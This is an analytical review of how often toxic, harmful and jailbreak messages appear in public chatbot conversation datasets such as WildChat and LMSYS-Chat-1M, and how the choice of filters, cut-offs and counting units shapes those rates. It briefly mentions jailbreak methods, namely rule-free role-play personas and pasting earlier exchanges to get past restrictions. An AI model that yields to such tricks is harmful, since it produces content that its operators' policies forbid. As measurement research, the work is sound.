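# How often jailbreaks and harmful requests appear in public chatbot conversation datasets

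## The datasets and the tools used to label them

Since 2023, several research groups have published large collections of real conversations between people and chatbots. AI companies mostly keep such logs private, so outside researchers use these collections to study what users ask for and how chatbots reply. Many studies have used them to estimate how much of the traffic is abusive or dangerous, and how often users send jailbreak prompts, which are messages meant to get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions.

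The estimates vary widely. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's free content filter flagged 0.16% of user messages in ShareGPT, a collection of chats that people had chosen to publish. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI's filter flagged 54,427 of one million conversations, or 5.4%, as unsafe. A toxicity screen removed about a third of the conversations from the newest release of WildChat, taking out 1.54 million and leaving 3.20 million, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026).

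These figures measure different things. The ShareGPT figure is a share of single user messages, taken from chats that users chose to share. The LMSYS-Chat-1M figure is a share of whole conversations, and a conversation counts if at least one message from the user or the model was flagged. The WildChat figure is also a share of whole conversations, but it covers a longer period and later models, and the screening was probably stricter. In the earlier WildChat release, a conversation was removed if either of two filters flagged it, and the newer release seems to follow the same practice.

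### Where the conversations come from

To build WildChat, Zhao and colleagues put two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host AI demos. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4, and anyone could use them for free without an account. Visitors first had to agree to a screen explaining how the researchers would collect, use and share the data, then confirm in a pop-up that the data could be published. The first large release covers 9 April 2023 to the end of April 2024. The GPT-4 service was down from July to October 2023 for lack of budget. GPT-3.5 models account for about three quarters of the conversations.

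A turn is one user message with the chatbot's reply, and a conversation is the whole chat from first message to last. WildChat's server logged only turns, each with the earlier history attached, so the researchers rebuilt the conversations by matching histories, IP addresses and browser details. They got 1,054,528 conversations from 2,713,695 turns, held back 14,743 for a benchmark and released the other 1,039,785 (elsewhere the WildChat paper gives 1,009,245). About 41% of the conversations have more than one turn and 3.7% have more than ten. A filter has more chances to find something in a long conversation.

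Ai2, the institute that distributes WildChat, offers both full and filtered versions. The filtered version of the one-million release has 837,989 rows, and any toxic content in it is what the filters missed. The newer collection, WildChat-4.8M, also comes in both forms, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini account for 90% of the conversations in its filtered form. The collection is very repetitive. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* kept 1,016,665 conversations after removing duplicates and non-English conversations, and in about three quarters of them the user's first message contained a seven-word string that occurs more than 100 times in the corpus. A few popular templates could therefore substantially change any percentage calculated from the data.

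LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website that Zheng and colleagues ran from April to August 2023. It hosted a demo of Vicuna, an open model trained on ShareGPT conversations, and Chatbot Arena, which let visitors compare two models side by side. The site was free and needed no registration, and users consented by accepting the terms of use. It served 25 models, but Vicuna was the default, and Vicuna-13B alone accounts for 490,712 of the million conversations. Zheng and colleagues class Vicuna among the open models without safety-related training, so a figure for harmful replies across the whole dataset largely reflects one model with few safeguards.

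The researchers removed conversations with personal information, kept the unsafe ones, and attached the output of OpenAI's filter to every message. They also noticed groups of near-identical messages that scripts may have submitted in bulk. This is hard to check because LMSYS-Chat-1M has no timestamps or user identifiers, as Kireyev (2026, *RAW*) points out in a study of how users react to refusals. WildChat has both (the identifier is a scrambled IP address), so a researcher can find out whether a thousand jailbreak prompts came from a thousand people or from ten, which is impossible with LMSYS-Chat-1M.

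ToxicChat is far smaller but valuable for its human labels. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled messages sent to the Vicuna demo from 30 March to 12 April 2023, then dropped non-English text and prompts of fewer than three words. They kept only the first exchange of each conversation, so the dataset doesn't include later turns in which a user who started innocently might escalate.

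The shared-link corpora consist of conversations that users chose to publish. The best known, ShareGPT, came from a now-closed site that invited people to post their "wildest" ChatGPT conversations, according to Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered a newer set from five commercial chatbots. *sharetrawl*, a dataset last updated in September 2026, extends that set to 244,484 conversations on nine platforms.

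| Collection | Size | Period | Languages | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first large release | 1,039,785 conversations | April 2023 to April 2024 | 68 | GPT-3.5-Turbo (76%), GPT-4 (24%) |
| WildChat-4.8M, filtered | 3,199,860 conversations | April 2023 to July 2025 | 76 | OpenAI models, mostly GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 conversations | April to August 2023 | 154 | 25 models, Vicuna-13B in 49% of conversations |
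| ToxicChat | 10,166 first messages | 30 March to 12 April 2023 | English | Vicuna |
| ShareGPT | 94,145 conversations | No dates in the data | 41 | ChatGPT |
| ShareChat | 142,808 conversations | April 2023 to October 2025 | 95 | ChatGPT (72%), Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude |

The numbers in the language column are only roughly comparable because the teams used different detection software. For example, Zheng and colleagues count 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, while Zhao and colleagues count 65 in the same data.

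Zhao and colleagues warn that WildChat's users were not typical. Hugging Face draws people who work in IT, and members of several subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) may be over-represented because links to the chatbots circulated there. The researchers also suspect that anonymity raised the share of toxic content by attracting people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a site with registration. Ai2 repeats this point on the dataset's page. The evidence is thin, because the paper cites a discussion on the forum Hacker News and offers no measurement. The LMSYS site did not require registration either, so anonymity alone is unlikely to explain a gap between the two datasets. Kireyev describes both user bases as skewed toward enthusiasts and testers and advises against applying the study's effect sizes to consumer products. The same caution seems right for rates of harmful content.

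### How a message gets its label

Almost every published rate depends on software, because nobody can read a million conversations. The most common tool is OpenAI Moderation, the free filter behind the 0.16% and 5.4% figures. It scores text in several categories and returns a yes-or-no flag. The 2023 and 2024 studies report five categories: sexual content, harassment, hate, self-harm and violence. The list doesn't include fraud, malware or attempts to get round a chatbot's restrictions. Lin and colleagues say OpenAI trained the filter on public toxicity datasets, mostly from social media, and on data from its own products. OpenAI also replaces the filter from time to time. A new version came out on 25 August 2023, just as collection for LMSYS-Chat-1M was ending, so "flagged by OpenAI Moderation" can mean different things in different papers. Some researchers ignore the flag and use the scores.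 Kireyev, for instance, treats every opening message whose highest category score is above 0.01 as risky, a threshold set deliberately low to include the range of scores where refusals happen.

Detoxify is an open-source classifier that gives a text seven scores between 0 and 1, including scores for general toxicity, insult, threat and sexual explicitness. Researchers have to choose the cut-off above which a text counts as toxic. In the WildChat paper, Zhao and colleagues say they chose 0.1 after initial experiments, and Yan and colleagues used the same cut-off to allow comparison. Creo and colleagues chose 0.5, so a message that scores 0.3 would not count as toxic in their study but would in the other two. Detoxify also supports only some languages, and Yan and colleagues left out turns in the others, which matters for datasets where much of the text is not in English.

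Perspective is a commercial tool trained on user comments from sites such as Wikipedia. It also returns a score, and its documentation recommended a cut-off of 0.7 when Lin and colleagues tested it. Its definition of toxicity, quoted in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), is a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment "likely to make people leave a discussion". This definition suits news comments better than chatbot conversations, where there is no group discussion to leave and a user can politely ask for something harmful. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) call the tool the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement. According to the Perspective API website, the last day of service is 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to rerun the studies that relied on it.

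ToxicChat is one of those studies, even though its labels come from people. Four researchers first labelled a trial set of 720 messages and agreed on 96% of them. To save work, they then labelled any message with a Perspective score below about 0.04 as non-toxic without reading it. The trial had suggested that this would miss one toxic message in 48. In the first stage, 4,668 of 7,599 messages fell below the threshold. Two annotators read each remaining message, and the team settled disagreements by discussion. They also ran GPT-4 over the messages labelled non-toxic to find any toxic ones that the annotators had overlooked.

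LLM judges are the newest method. The researcher writes a prompt that describes the category, and a language model applies it to each item. This works for categories that a toxicity filter cannot detect, such as refusals, in which the model declines a request for safety reasons or says it cannot do the task. Kireyev gave the first reply in each conversation to GPT-5.4-mini with a prompt for detecting refusals, and used WildGuard, an openly available safety classifier, where OpenAI's content filter rejected the call. The two models agreed on 89% of the replies that both labelled. That is decent agreement, but when refusals make up a tenth of replies or less, disagreement on the other 11% could change the refusal rate substantially.

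Judge models can refuse to label messages. When Zheng and colleagues asked several models in 2023 to moderate messages, Llama-2-7B-chat refused nearly every task and Claude-2 refused some. A judge's output may also need a cut-off, as Detoxify's does. In one set-up in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, the model rates each comment from 0 to 100, and the researchers flag the highest-rated comments until the flagged share equals the share in the human labels. This is a fair way to compare which comments the model and humans pick out, but it can't measure how common toxicity is, because the human labels determine the flagged share.

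Two measures describe how good a labelling tool is. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly toxic, and recall is the share of truly toxic items that the tool flags. Suppose that 70 of 1,000 messages are toxic, and that a filter flags 20, of which 15 are among the 70. Its precision is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and its recall is 15 out of 70, or 21%. Someone who knows only the filter's output would report a toxicity rate of 2% when the true rate is 7%. In general,

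flagged share = true share × recall ÷ precision.

The flagged share equals the true share only when recall and precision are equal. It can also be too high, especially for rare things. If 5 messages in 1,000 are jailbreak prompts, and a judge catches all 5 but mislabels 1% of the rest, it will flag about 15, three times the true number, even though it labels 99% of messages correctly.

### Four things that "harmful" can mean

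Even if the tools made no errors, their labels would be ambiguous, because the studies use words like "toxic", "unsafe" and "harmful" for at least four things: offensive words, a request that some policy forbids, a trick to get around a chatbot's restrictions, and a harmful reply. These often occur together, but they don't have to.

A toxicity filter may well flag a request to translate a stream of insults, which few policies would forbid, and may miss a polite question about forging a prescription, which most would. Whether a request is forbidden also depends on whose rules apply. Some policies allow sexual fiction, for example, and others do not. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses WildChat-4.8M to test how often an open-weight model refuses ordinary requests, notes that some prompts that remain after a toxicity screen may still be harmful under a different safety policy.

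Jailbreaks are harder to spot from wording alone. A typical one asks the chatbot to play a character with no rules, which can look like harmless fiction. The question that follows the role-play may be dangerous or innocent. Lin and colleagues noticed such messages in their first round of annotation and gave them a separate jailbreak label in addition to the toxicity label.

A harmful reply depends on the model as much as on the user, since one chatbot will answer a message that another refuses. Some studies label only the user's message and others only the reply, so the same item can get opposite labels. *CourtGuard* (2026), which tests a method for judging conversations against a written policy, found this in ToxicChat, where several items have a toxic or jailbreaking prompt and an empty reply. Such an item can count as toxic in ToxicChat because its annotators labelled the prompt, but it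 has to be labelled safe under a policy based on the chatbot's output.

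## How much text automatic filters flag in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M were each released with a count of text flagged by automatic filters. Zhao and colleagues used two filters on WildChat and counted individual messages, while Zheng and colleagues used one on LMSYS-Chat-1M and counted whole conversations. Both counts cover chatbots from 2023 and early 2024.

### Two filters on WildChat

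Zhao and colleagues ran Detoxify, with their cut-off of 0.1, and OpenAI Moderation over both sides of the WildChat conversations.

| | User turns flagged | Chatbot turns flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 8.12% | 3.91% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| Either filter | 10.46% | 6.58% |
| Both filters | 3.73% | 2.50% |

WildChat has more than 2.5 million turns, so 10.46% amounts to over 260,000 user messages. Depending on which row they quote, writers can accurately cite the same measurement to present WildChat's users as fairly civil (3.73%) or to raise alarm (10.46%).

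The rows differ so much because the two filters often flag different messages. OpenAI's filter flagged only 46% of the user messages that Detoxify flagged, and Detoxify flagged 62% of those that OpenAI's filter flagged. Nearly two thirds of all flagged user messages were flagged by only one filter. Part of the reason is probably that the Detoxify threshold of 0.1 includes messages with quite low scores. The filters also cover different types of content. For example, only OpenAI's has a category for self-harm.

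Zhao, Ren and colleagues read messages flagged only by Detoxify and messages flagged only by OpenAI's filter, and report in *(InThe)WildChat*, an earlier draft of the WildChat paper, that both sets really were toxic. They concluded that using two filters finds more of the toxic content. If every flag were correct, at least 10.46% of user messages would be toxic. The check is good evidence that each filter catches things the other misses, but weak evidence about how many flags are mistakes, because the draft doesn't give the number of messages they read or their definition of toxicity.

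The gap between users and chatbots also depends on the filter. Detoxify flagged user messages about twice as often as chatbot replies. OpenAI Moderation also flagged user messages more often, but by less than one percentage point. This may be because Detoxify responds more to crude wording, and a chatbot may answer a crude request in polished prose.

### Flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M

In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues counted 54,427 of the million conversations (5.4%) as unsafe because each had at least one flagged message. This percentage is usually higher than the percentage of individual messages flagged in the same data. It also doesn't separate user messages from model replies, so a conversation where the user typed abuse and got a polite refusal counts the same as one where an innocent question got an obscene answer.

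Zheng and colleagues expect the real number of harmful conversations to be higher than 54,427 (5.4%), because they read sample conversations and found many potentially harmful ones that the filter had not flagged. But mistaken flags would inflate that figure, and the paper does not estimate how common they are.

The dataset includes the filter's output for each message, so researchers can also count flags by message. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) did this for the English part of the data, which has 777,453 conversations and 1,498,473 user turns. The filter had flagged 3.65% of those user turns, or about 54,700 messages. (The similar figure of 54,427 is for conversations in all languages.) The rate was 4.03% for the first message of a conversation and 3.25% for later ones. Many users therefore seem to have opened with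 the objectionable request rather than working up to it.

Many of these messages are copies, so counting them overstates how many different things people asked for. Zeng and colleagues report that 37.4% of the flagged turns in their study exactly repeated an earlier one. Their flagged turns include some that matched the researchers' own list of hostile phrases, so the figure for OpenAI's filter alone may differ.

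The rate also varies widely by model. Zeng and colleagues compared the 24 models with at least 2,000 English conversations each. The share of conversations in which the filter flagged a user message for harassment or hate ranged from 0.54% for Claude-1 to 7.21% for FastChat-T5-3B, a small open model. The models' replies probably don't explain this range, because the flag rate for first messages, which users sent before the model had replied, varied even more, from 0.20% to 7.03%. After the researchers removed duplicate opening messages, the highest rate was still about 15 times the lowest.

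Zeng and colleagues conclude that most of the variation comes from differences in who uses each model. They can't tell whether different people chose different models or the same people changed their prompts to suit the model, because the data doesn't record which of the site's interfaces a visitor was using. In either case, the 5.4% for the whole dataset depends partly on which models the site offered, and could have been noticeably different with the same visitors and other models.

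### Both datasets under one filter

To compare the two datasets in the same unit, Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI Moderation on both and counted single turns in each.

| | User turns flagged | Chatbot turns flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.08% | 4.12% |

On this measure, the filter flagged user messages in WildChat about twice as often as in LMSYS-Chat-1M. However, the LMSYS figures come from a random subset of 1,000 examples, so chance could have affected them considerably.

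How much room depends on what an "example" is. It is probably a conversation, because 1,000 single messages cannot give a rate of 3.08%: 30 flagged messages would be 3.0% and 31 would be 3.1%. Conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M have two turns on average, so the subset would contain about 2,000 user messages, of which about 62 had a flag. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

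where p is the measured share and n is the number of messages. With p = 0.0308 and n = 2,000, the margin is about 0.8 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 2.3% to 3.8%.

This margin is a little too small because the formula assumes that messages are independent, and messages in the same conversation usually aren't. A user whose first message is flagged is more likely than average to send another flagged message. Treating each conversation as a single observation is more cautious. Then n is 1,000, the margin is about 1.1 points and the range is roughly 2.0% to 4.2%.

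WildChat's 6.05% is far outside both ranges, so sampling error can't explain the gap in user messages. The full count by Zeng and colleagues supports this. Their 3.65%, from nearly 1.5 million messages, is inside both ranges, although they covered only English and used the flags supplied with the dataset, which may come from a different version of the filter. WildChat's rate for user messages was between 1.7 and 2 times the LMSYS rate, depending on which LMSYS estimate is used.

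The comparison of replies is much less certain. The same calculation for the 4.12% gives a margin of 0.9 points, or 1.2 on the cautious assumption, which puts the upper end of the range at 5.0% or 5.4%. WildChat's 5.18% falls between those two numbers, so this evidence is too weak to conclude that WildChat's chatbots produced more flagged text than the models on the LMSYS site.

In the LMSYS sample, the filter flagged replies more often than user messages, the reverse of the pattern in WildChat. One would expect this from a site whose default model, Vicuna, had few safeguards, but the sample is again small and the difference is only about one percentage point.

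Zhao and colleagues also ran the same filter on other datasets, where the contrast is much larger. Their earlier draft gives a rate of 0.53% of user turns for Open Assistant, whose prompts were crowdsourced, 0.01% for Alpaca, whose prompts were generated by a language model, and 0.00% for Dolly, whose prompts were written by experts. All three sets were produced as training material, so it isn't surprising that the filter flagged so little. The low rates are mainly a reason not to treat such datasets as a stand-in for what users type. Later data from real users is closer to LMSYS-Chat-1M. OpenAI's filter flagged 2.9% of user turns in the newer shared chats that Yan and colleagues collected.

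### How the rates changed over time

Zhao and colleagues also charted the share of WildChat messages flagged each month. In April and May 2023, a higher share of replies than of user messages was flagged. After June, the rate for replies fell sharply and stayed below the rate for user messages.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to a model update, though in the earlier draft they wrote only that they suspected it. The timing fits, since OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), published on 13 June, announced new versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Applications that used the general model names would switch to them automatically on 27 June. A note added in July lists refusal behaviour among the things OpenAI tries to improve in new versions, but includes no claim that the June models refused more.

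An independent test only partly supports the explanation. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same sensitive questions to the March and June versions of both models. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of the questions in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. Since about three quarters of WildChat's conversations used GPT-3.5, the update should, on these numbers, have had little effect on the rate or even raised it. However, the test questions were not a sample of what WildChat's users asked for, and most of the flagged text in WildChat is sexual, so a model could have become stricter about erotic stories and still answered a few more of the test questions.

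The drop could also have come from a change in the mix of models. WildChat's GPT-4 service had no traffic from July to October 2023, so GPT-4 conversations disappeared from the data just after the update. If GPT-4's replies were flagged more often than GPT-3.5's, which the March results from Chen and colleagues make plausible, the overall rate would have fallen even if neither model had changed. Charting GPT-3.5 on its own would settle this. If its flagged share also fell at the end of June, the update is the likely cause.

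The drop seems real, because Creo and colleagues also found it in a 2025 reanalysis that used a different method. They compared Detoxify scores over time using Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a random message from a second group (such as a different month) scores higher than a random message from the first, minus the probability that it scores lower. Zero means no overall shift, and they treat anything between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible. For replies, the delta was −0.217 in June 2023. Changes in the other months were no larger than 0.052, apart from a rise of 0.125 in the last month of the data. They attribute both the June drop and the final rise to model updates.

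An update on 27 June could have affected only the last four days of June. The date therefore makes sense only if the comparison is between June and July, which would match the charts by Zhao and colleagues.

For user messages, Creo and colleagues report an average delta of −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.18, and describe toxicity as stable. They take this, together with the fall in the toxicity of replies, as a sign that safety mechanisms improved while users kept trying the same things. "No clear trend" would be a better description than "stable", because a standard deviation of 0.18 is possible only if at least one monthly change was beyond the 0.15 they treat as negligible.

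Cliff's delta also measures something different from a flagged share. It uses the ranking of all the scores, and most WildChat messages are harmless, so delta would fall if harmless replies became slightly blander, even if the number of toxic replies stayed the same. Creo and colleagues also sampled up to 10,000 conversations of each of three kinds from each dataset: toxic on both sides, toxic only on the user's side, and neither. Toxic conversations therefore make up a far larger share of their sample than of WildChat.

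The draft of the WildChat paper by Zhao and colleagues covers 1,646,031 turns up to 9 November 2023, and OpenAI's filter flagged 6.70% of the user turns and 6.25% of the replies. The published version adds roughly a million turns, up to the end of April 2024, and the rates fall to 6.05% and 5.18%. If the older turns kept the same flags, the filter flagged only about 5% of the added user turns and a little over 3% of the added replies. The older flags may have changed, though, if the researchers reran the filter after OpenAI had changed it.

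So the rate for user messages probably also fell somewhat, though less than the rate for replies. In the draft, Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be because users send fewer inappropriate requests after a chatbot refuses one. Their evidence is that the two monthly rates tend to rise and fall together. That would also happen if fewer toxic requests led to fewer toxic replies, or if some users who wanted explicit material left once the chatbot began refusing.

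### What a flag establishes

A flag means that one version of a filter scored a message above a threshold in at least one category. Zeng and colleagues point out that the filter scored each message in LMSYS-Chat-1M in isolation, so the score doesn't reflect the rest of the conversation. A flag doesn't prove that the user meant harm, that the request broke the chatbot's rules or that the chatbot complied.

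A message that quotes a racist remark in order to argue against it is harmless, but it contains most of the words that would lead a filter to flag it as hate. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's, and found that all of them were too quick to flag this kind of counter-speech, as well as slurs that members of a group have reclaimed for their own use. The audit used collections of hate speech and similar text, not chatbot conversations, so its error rates don't carry over to WildChat. The same type of error very likely occurs there, though, since people ask chatbots to help them analyse, translate or answer offensive text.

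Even when flagged text is offensive, the flag can mislead about what the user was doing. Zeng and colleagues used an LLM judge to check 223 user messages that OpenAI's filter had flagged for harassment or hate but that their own list of hostile phrases had not picked up. The judge found that the offensive content was aimed at the chatbot in only 8.1% of them. Most of the others were attempts to get the model to produce something toxic, such as a racist joke. Harassment flags are therefore a poor measure of how often people insult chatbots.

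A message without a flag may still be harmful. Zheng and colleagues give an example from LMSYS-Chat-1M in which the user wrote a question about how to kill a neighbour and get away with it, began an answer and told the model to continue. They say it belongs in the violence category, but the version of OpenAI's filter they used did not flag it. They also list harmful messages that the August 2023 version missed, including a plain one-sentence request for a story involving rape.

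## Messages, conversations and cut-offs: how counting choices change the rate

In WildChat, at least one of the two filters flagged 10.46% of user messages and 6.58% of chatbot replies. Counting whole conversations instead of messages raises the rate to between 15% and 19% in roughly the same data. The same kind of count gives 32.5% in the enlarged release of August 2025. This further increase is harder to explain, and the published numbers rule out only some of the possible causes.

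### From messages to conversations

Zhao and colleagues treat a conversation as toxic if either filter flagged any message in it. Suppose that a filter flags each user message with probability u and each reply with probability c, and that the flags are independent of one another. A single turn then escapes with probability (1 − u)(1 − c). A conversation of n turns escapes only if every turn does, so the chance that it contains at least one flag is

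1 − (1 − u)^n (1 − c)^n.

With WildChat's rates and its average of 2.54 turns, the formula gives about 36%. That is slightly too high even if flags are independent, because it treats every conversation as average in length. About 59% of WildChat's conversations have a single turn, and the formula gives 16% for those. The others average about 4.8 turns, and it gives 57% for them. The weighted average of the two groups is about 33%.

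The true share is roughly half of this. The filtered version of the first large release has 837,989 conversations, but the size of the matching full version is less certain. The WildChat paper gives 1,039,785, which would mean the filters flagged 19% of conversations. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025), which builds a question-answering dataset from the full version, gives around 990,000, which would mean 15%. Such discrepancies arise partly because WildChat's maintainers delete material on request. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how people write stories with chatbots, used a version from which the maintainers had already removed some users. If the full and filtered counts come from different dates, subtracting one from the other can therefore misstate the flagged share by several percentage points.

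The gap between 33% and the true share arises because flags cluster in the same conversations. At WildChat's rates there are 2.54 × (0.1046 + 0.0658), or about 0.43, flagged messages per conversation. If 15% to 19% of conversations contain all of them, each flagged conversation has between 2.2 and 2.8 on average. With independent flags it would have about 1.3. Clustering is expected, since someone writing an erotic story tends to ask for several instalments, and a chatbot that complies will produce flagged replies too. Yan and colleagues found the same pattern in ShareChat, where conversations with more toxic user messages also had more toxic replies on all five platforms, with rank correlations between 0.45 and 0.66.

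The gap is even larger in LMSYS-Chat-1M. If flags were independent, its sampled message rates of 3.08% for users and 4.12% for models would mean that about 14% of conversations contained a flag, but Zheng and colleagues counted 5.4%. The small sample behind the message rates may explain part of this, but clustering probably explains most of it. Converting a message rate into a conversation rate therefore requires knowing how strongly the flags cluster. As long as they do cluster, the calculation that assumes independence gives an upper limit on the conversation rate.

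### Where to set the cut-off

Zhao and colleagues used a Detoxify cut-off of 0.1, and Creo and colleagues used 0.5. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), which tests language models on real multi-turn conversations, used a higher cut-off, 0.7, to discard conversations.

The right cut-off depends on the purpose. A low cut-off makes sense for cleaning a dataset, because losing some harmless conversations matters little. The same cut-off will inflate an estimate of how common toxic content is, unless someone checks how many of the low-scoring messages are toxic.

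Nobody seems to have published WildChat's rates at a Detoxify cut-off of 0.5, but the existing figures limit what they could be. Raising the cut-off can remove only Detoxify's flags, so the share of user messages flagged by either filter would fall from 10.46% to no lower than 6.05%, the share OpenAI's filter flagged. For replies, it would fall from 6.58% to no lower than 5.18%. Detoxify's own rate for user messages, 8.12% at a cut-off of 0.1, has no such minimum and could fall substantially.

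Comparing two shared-link datasets gives a hint of how much the cut-off matters. With a cut-off of 0.1, Yan and colleagues found that Detoxify flagged 4.1% of user messages and 1.6% of replies. In *sharetrawl*, which uses 0.5, it flagged 1.69% of all messages. The datasets contain different mixes of chatbots, so the cut-off is only one possible reason for the difference. *sharetrawl* also applies its cut-off only to Detoxify's general toxicity score, and would flag more messages if it counted those where any of the seven scores passed the cut-off.

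A low cut-off matters more when counting conversations than when counting messages, because one borderline message is enough to flag the whole conversation. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag 18% of harmless ten-turn conversations (20 messages).

### The jump in WildChat-4.8M

The August 2025 release has 4,743,336 conversations in its full version, according to the *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M-Full*, and 3,199,860 in its filtered version, which leaves out 1,543,476 conversations, or 32.5% of the full version. Before publishing the full version, the maintainers deleted another 60,854 conversations that OpenAI's filter had flagged as "sexual/minors". Including these would raise the flagged share to 33.4% of the original 4,804,190 conversations.

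| | First large release | WildChat-4.8M |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, full version | 990,000 to 1,039,785 | 4,743,336 |
| Conversations, filtered version | 837,989 | 3,199,860 |
| Flagged share | 15% to 19% | 32.5% |
| Exact repeats in the filtered version | 1.4% | 10.3% |
| English conversations whose first message has a very common seven-word string | 36% | 76% |

Both figures count conversations, so the unit can't explain the rise. The change in conversation length would seem to lower the rate. Yan and colleagues give an average of 1.61 turns for the filtered version of WildChat-4.8M, compared with 2.54 in the first large release. Part of that drop occurs because filtering removes long conversations more often than short ones. But if conversations did become shorter, each one contained fewer messages that the filters could flag.

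A stricter filter is a more plausible cause. The dataset card gives the same rule as before, that a flag from either filter is enough, but it doesn't give the Detoxify cut-off or the version of OpenAI's filter. The card's update notes mention a data processing script, which should contain at least the cut-off.

The overlap between the releases limits how much new flags on older conversations could have raised the rate. After removing exact repeats, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* found 826,319 conversations in the older filtered version, and 758,979 of them were also in the newer one. At most, the other 67,340, or 8%, went from unflagged to flagged, though some may be missing because the maintainers deleted or edited them. Even if all of them were newly flagged, the flagged share of the older conversations would have risen only to between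 22% and 26%.

A stricter filter can explain only part of the rise if the maintainers rescored everything for the new release. But if they kept the old labels and scored only the new conversations, the overlap is no evidence about the new settings, and a stricter filter could still be the main cause.

In either case, most of the increase comes from the about 3.7 million conversations added since the first large release. Subtracting the older flagged conversations from the new flagged total implies that the filters flagged between 34% and 38% of the additions. This assumes that the new release contains everything in the old one except deleted conversations.

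The added conversations differ from the old ones in several ways, including much longer user messages. Yan and colleagues counted an average of 1,993 tokens (words or pieces of words) per user message in the filtered version of WildChat-4.8M, whereas Zhao and colleagues counted 206 in the draft release of 2023. The standard deviation of the new figure is 8,800 tokens, so a few enormous messages account for part of the high average. A longer message has more room for something offensive, but the effect depends on how the maintainers handled text too long for a filter to read at once. They could have cut it short, or split it into pieces and kept the highest score.

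Some of the long messages contain whole conversations. According to *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), many users tried to get around restrictions in the WildChat service by pasting earlier exchanges or worked examples into their first message. The dataset records such a message as one user turn, however many exchanges it contains. This makes the average number of turns too low, and a filter may flag a user message for text that a chatbot wrote.

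The models also changed. GPT-4o produced 53% of the conversations in the full version and GPT-4.1-mini another 20%. (*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* gives 90% for the two together, but that probably describes only the added conversations, because about a quarter of the distinct conversations in the filtered version are old ones with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.) If the newer models were more willing to write explicit fiction, the filters would have flagged more replies. The card doesn't break down the flagged conversations by model, so its figures can't confirm this.

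What people asked for also changed over time. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, used a language model to classify users' requests in the filtered version of WildChat-4.8M. Between March 2023 and August 2024, requests to write or edit text rose from 22.8% to 55.3% of conversations, while simple factual questions fell by about half. Writing requests include fiction, where sexual and violent content is common, so this shift could have raised the flagged share. But Hicke and Tomlinson stopped at the end of August 2024 because the later data looked so odd, and most of the growth in the flagged share seems to have come after that.

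### Repeated and scripted prompts

Some people evidently used WildChat's free chatbot as a back end for their own software, sending it large numbers of automated requests. Hicke and Tomlinson call a conversation templated if at least 99 others begin with the same 500 characters. They found 774 templates, which account for 39% of the filtered version of WildChat-4.8M. The most common, with 200,698 conversations, gives the chatbot a persona for a group chat in an online game. Others ask it to translate recipes or sort job advertisements. Nearly all of the ten largest templates arrived in intense bursts after September 2024.

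A single template can noticeably change the overall rate. Neither filter flagged the group-chat template. If slightly cruder wording had triggered one of them every time, the flagged share of WildChat-4.8M would have been 36.8% instead of 32.5%.

Automated traffic could account for all of the jump in the flagged share or none of it, because Hicke and Tomlinson examined only unflagged conversations. If none of the flagged conversations were templated, removing all the templates would raise the flagged share to 44%. If three quarters of them were, the share would fall to about 16.5%, close to that in the first large release.

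The published counts also cannot separate automated traffic from longer prompts, since a script that sends the same long instructions thousands of times produces both. A researcher with access to the full dataset could settle much of this, because it contains a timestamp for every conversation and both filters' results for every message. They could calculate the share month by month, without the templates and at a higher Detoxify cut-off.

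Zheng and colleagues found the suspected scripts in LMSYS-Chat-1M when they grouped user messages from 100,000 English conversations into 20 clusters by topic. Two clusters contained many messages built on the same template. The researchers left removing duplicates to later work, so their 5.4% includes any repeats.

The number of conversations removed as duplicates depends heavily on how a duplicate is defined. In the filtered version of the first large WildChat release, only 1.4% of conversations are exact copies of another. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* used a looser test, matching texts that share many short word sequences, and removed nearly half of the full version, leaving about 520,000 conversations. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which trains models to imitate users, describes one template that appears in as many as 81,196 WildChat conversations. It kept 384,336 conversations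 after removing near-duplicates.

The results of tests with a fixed threshold also depend on the size of the collection. The last row of the table above gives the share of first messages containing a seven-word string that appears more than 100 times in the corpus. A string is more likely to appear that often in three million conversations than in 800,000, so part of the rise from 36% to 76% would have occurred even if users had been no more repetitive.

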